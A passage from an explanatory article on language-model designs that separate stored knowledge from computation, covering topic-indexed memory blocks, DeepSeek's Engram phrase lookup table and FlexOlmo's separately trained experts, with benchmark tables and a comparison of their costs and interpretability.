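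| 410 million | 12.7 billion | 50 million | 41.8% | 45.9% |
| 1.4 billion | 21.1 billion | 153 million | 51.3% | 54.9% |

An ordinary model with 410 million parameters, trained on the same amount of text, scored 41.1 per cent. The memory added 4.8 points with little extra computing, but the complete system takes up about 30 times as much storage.

The researchers also blocked the one-sixteenth of the memory that best matched questions about the atomic numbers of chemical elements. The 410-million-parameter model's score on these questions fell from 70 to 20 per cent. Most of the knowledge was therefore in the blocks the index pointed to, though the test doesn't show how much other knowledge those blocks contained.

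DeepSeek's Engram uses a simpler index. The last two or three tokens of the text determine which entries the model retrieves from a table (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026, *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*). After "Alexander the Great", for example, it always retrieves the same lists of numbers. The model then uses the context to set how much weight to give them.

They compared two models with 26.7 billion parameters each: one with 5.7 billion of those parameters in such a table, and an ordinary one. Both models had most of their neurons in experts, like Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The models used the same number of parameters per token and were trained on the same text.

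| Test | Ordinary model | With lookup table |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 57.4% | 60.4% |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 48.8% | 50.7% |
| Facts of varying popularity (PopQA) | 19.2% | 19.4% |
| Varied reasoning tasks (BBH) | 50.9% | 55.9% |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 28.3% | 30.7% |

Smaller models performed best when the table had 20 to 25 per cent of the parameters that the model doesn't use on a given token. A much larger share left too few experts for calculation.

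When Cheng and colleagues switched off the table in the finished model, the model kept only 29 to 44 per cent of its scores on factual tests but 81 to 93 per cent on reading comprehension. They conclude that the table is the main store of the model's facts. Another explanation is that the model needs the table to recognise names. Without it, the model might fail to connect "Alexander the Great" with facts that are still elsewhere in its weights. This explanation fits better with the small gains on the two tests of specific facts, and with their finding that the model's fifth layer resembles roughly the twelfth layer of the ordinary model. Early layers seem to have less to do when a table has already identified the phrase.

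### Experts that people can add or remove

In most models with experts, all the experts train together, and nothing makes each one specialise in a subject that people would recognise. *FlexOlmo* (2025) trains them separately. Each owner of a private collection of data trains an expert on it without sharing the data, and the experts then work together without any joint training. Users of the combined model can leave out any expert.

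Adding experts to a general expert trained on public data raised scores by an average of 41 per cent over those of the general expert alone. The combined model also did better than a standard model with experts that was trained on all the data without restriction, using the same computing power. So separation did not reduce measured performance in this case.

Removing an expert also gives a stronger guarantee than removing neurons after ordinary training. The other experts never trained on the removed expert's data, so none of their abilities come from it. They may, however, have learned the same facts from other sources. If a private collection of news articles covers an election that public web pages also describe, removing the news expert won't erase the result from the model.

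### What separation costs and how readable the parts are

| Design | Scale tested | Effect on performance | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few non-zero weights | Tens of millions of non-zero weights | Worse for the same computing power | 100 to 1,000 times the computing power for equal ability |
| Memory blocks by topic | 1.4 billion parameters, plus 21.1 billion in memory | 3.6 to 4.6 points better on specific knowledge than with a general block | Total storage 16 to 32 times that of the shared model |
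| Lookup table by phrase | 26.7 billion parameters, compared at equal size | Better on knowledge, reasoning and code | Up to 2.8% slower in a test with a 100-billion-parameter table |
| Separately trained experts | Experts for seven special collections of data | 41% better than the general expert alone | A separate training run for each collection |

Separating where a model stores things therefore has little downside, and can even be useful, but separating every connection in the calculation has been very inefficient. Only the second kind of separation makes the contents much easier to read. In the smallest Apple model, the smallest blocks have about 860,000 parameters each, and each block reflects what the model learned from roughly 780,000 documents. People can inspect the documents to see what a block is about, but the block itself is as hard to read as any other set of weights. An entry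 in DeepSeek's table is no clearer, and several unrelated phrases may share it because the table has far fewer entries than there are possible phrases.

Researchers would still need something like parameter decomposition to find out what a block contains, and a memory of this kind is not the readable world-model that Ruthenis hopes for. But the index would reduce the work. To find out what the smallest Apple model stores about chemical elements, for example, researchers could start with the 0.4 per cent of memory blocks that it loads for a question about them.
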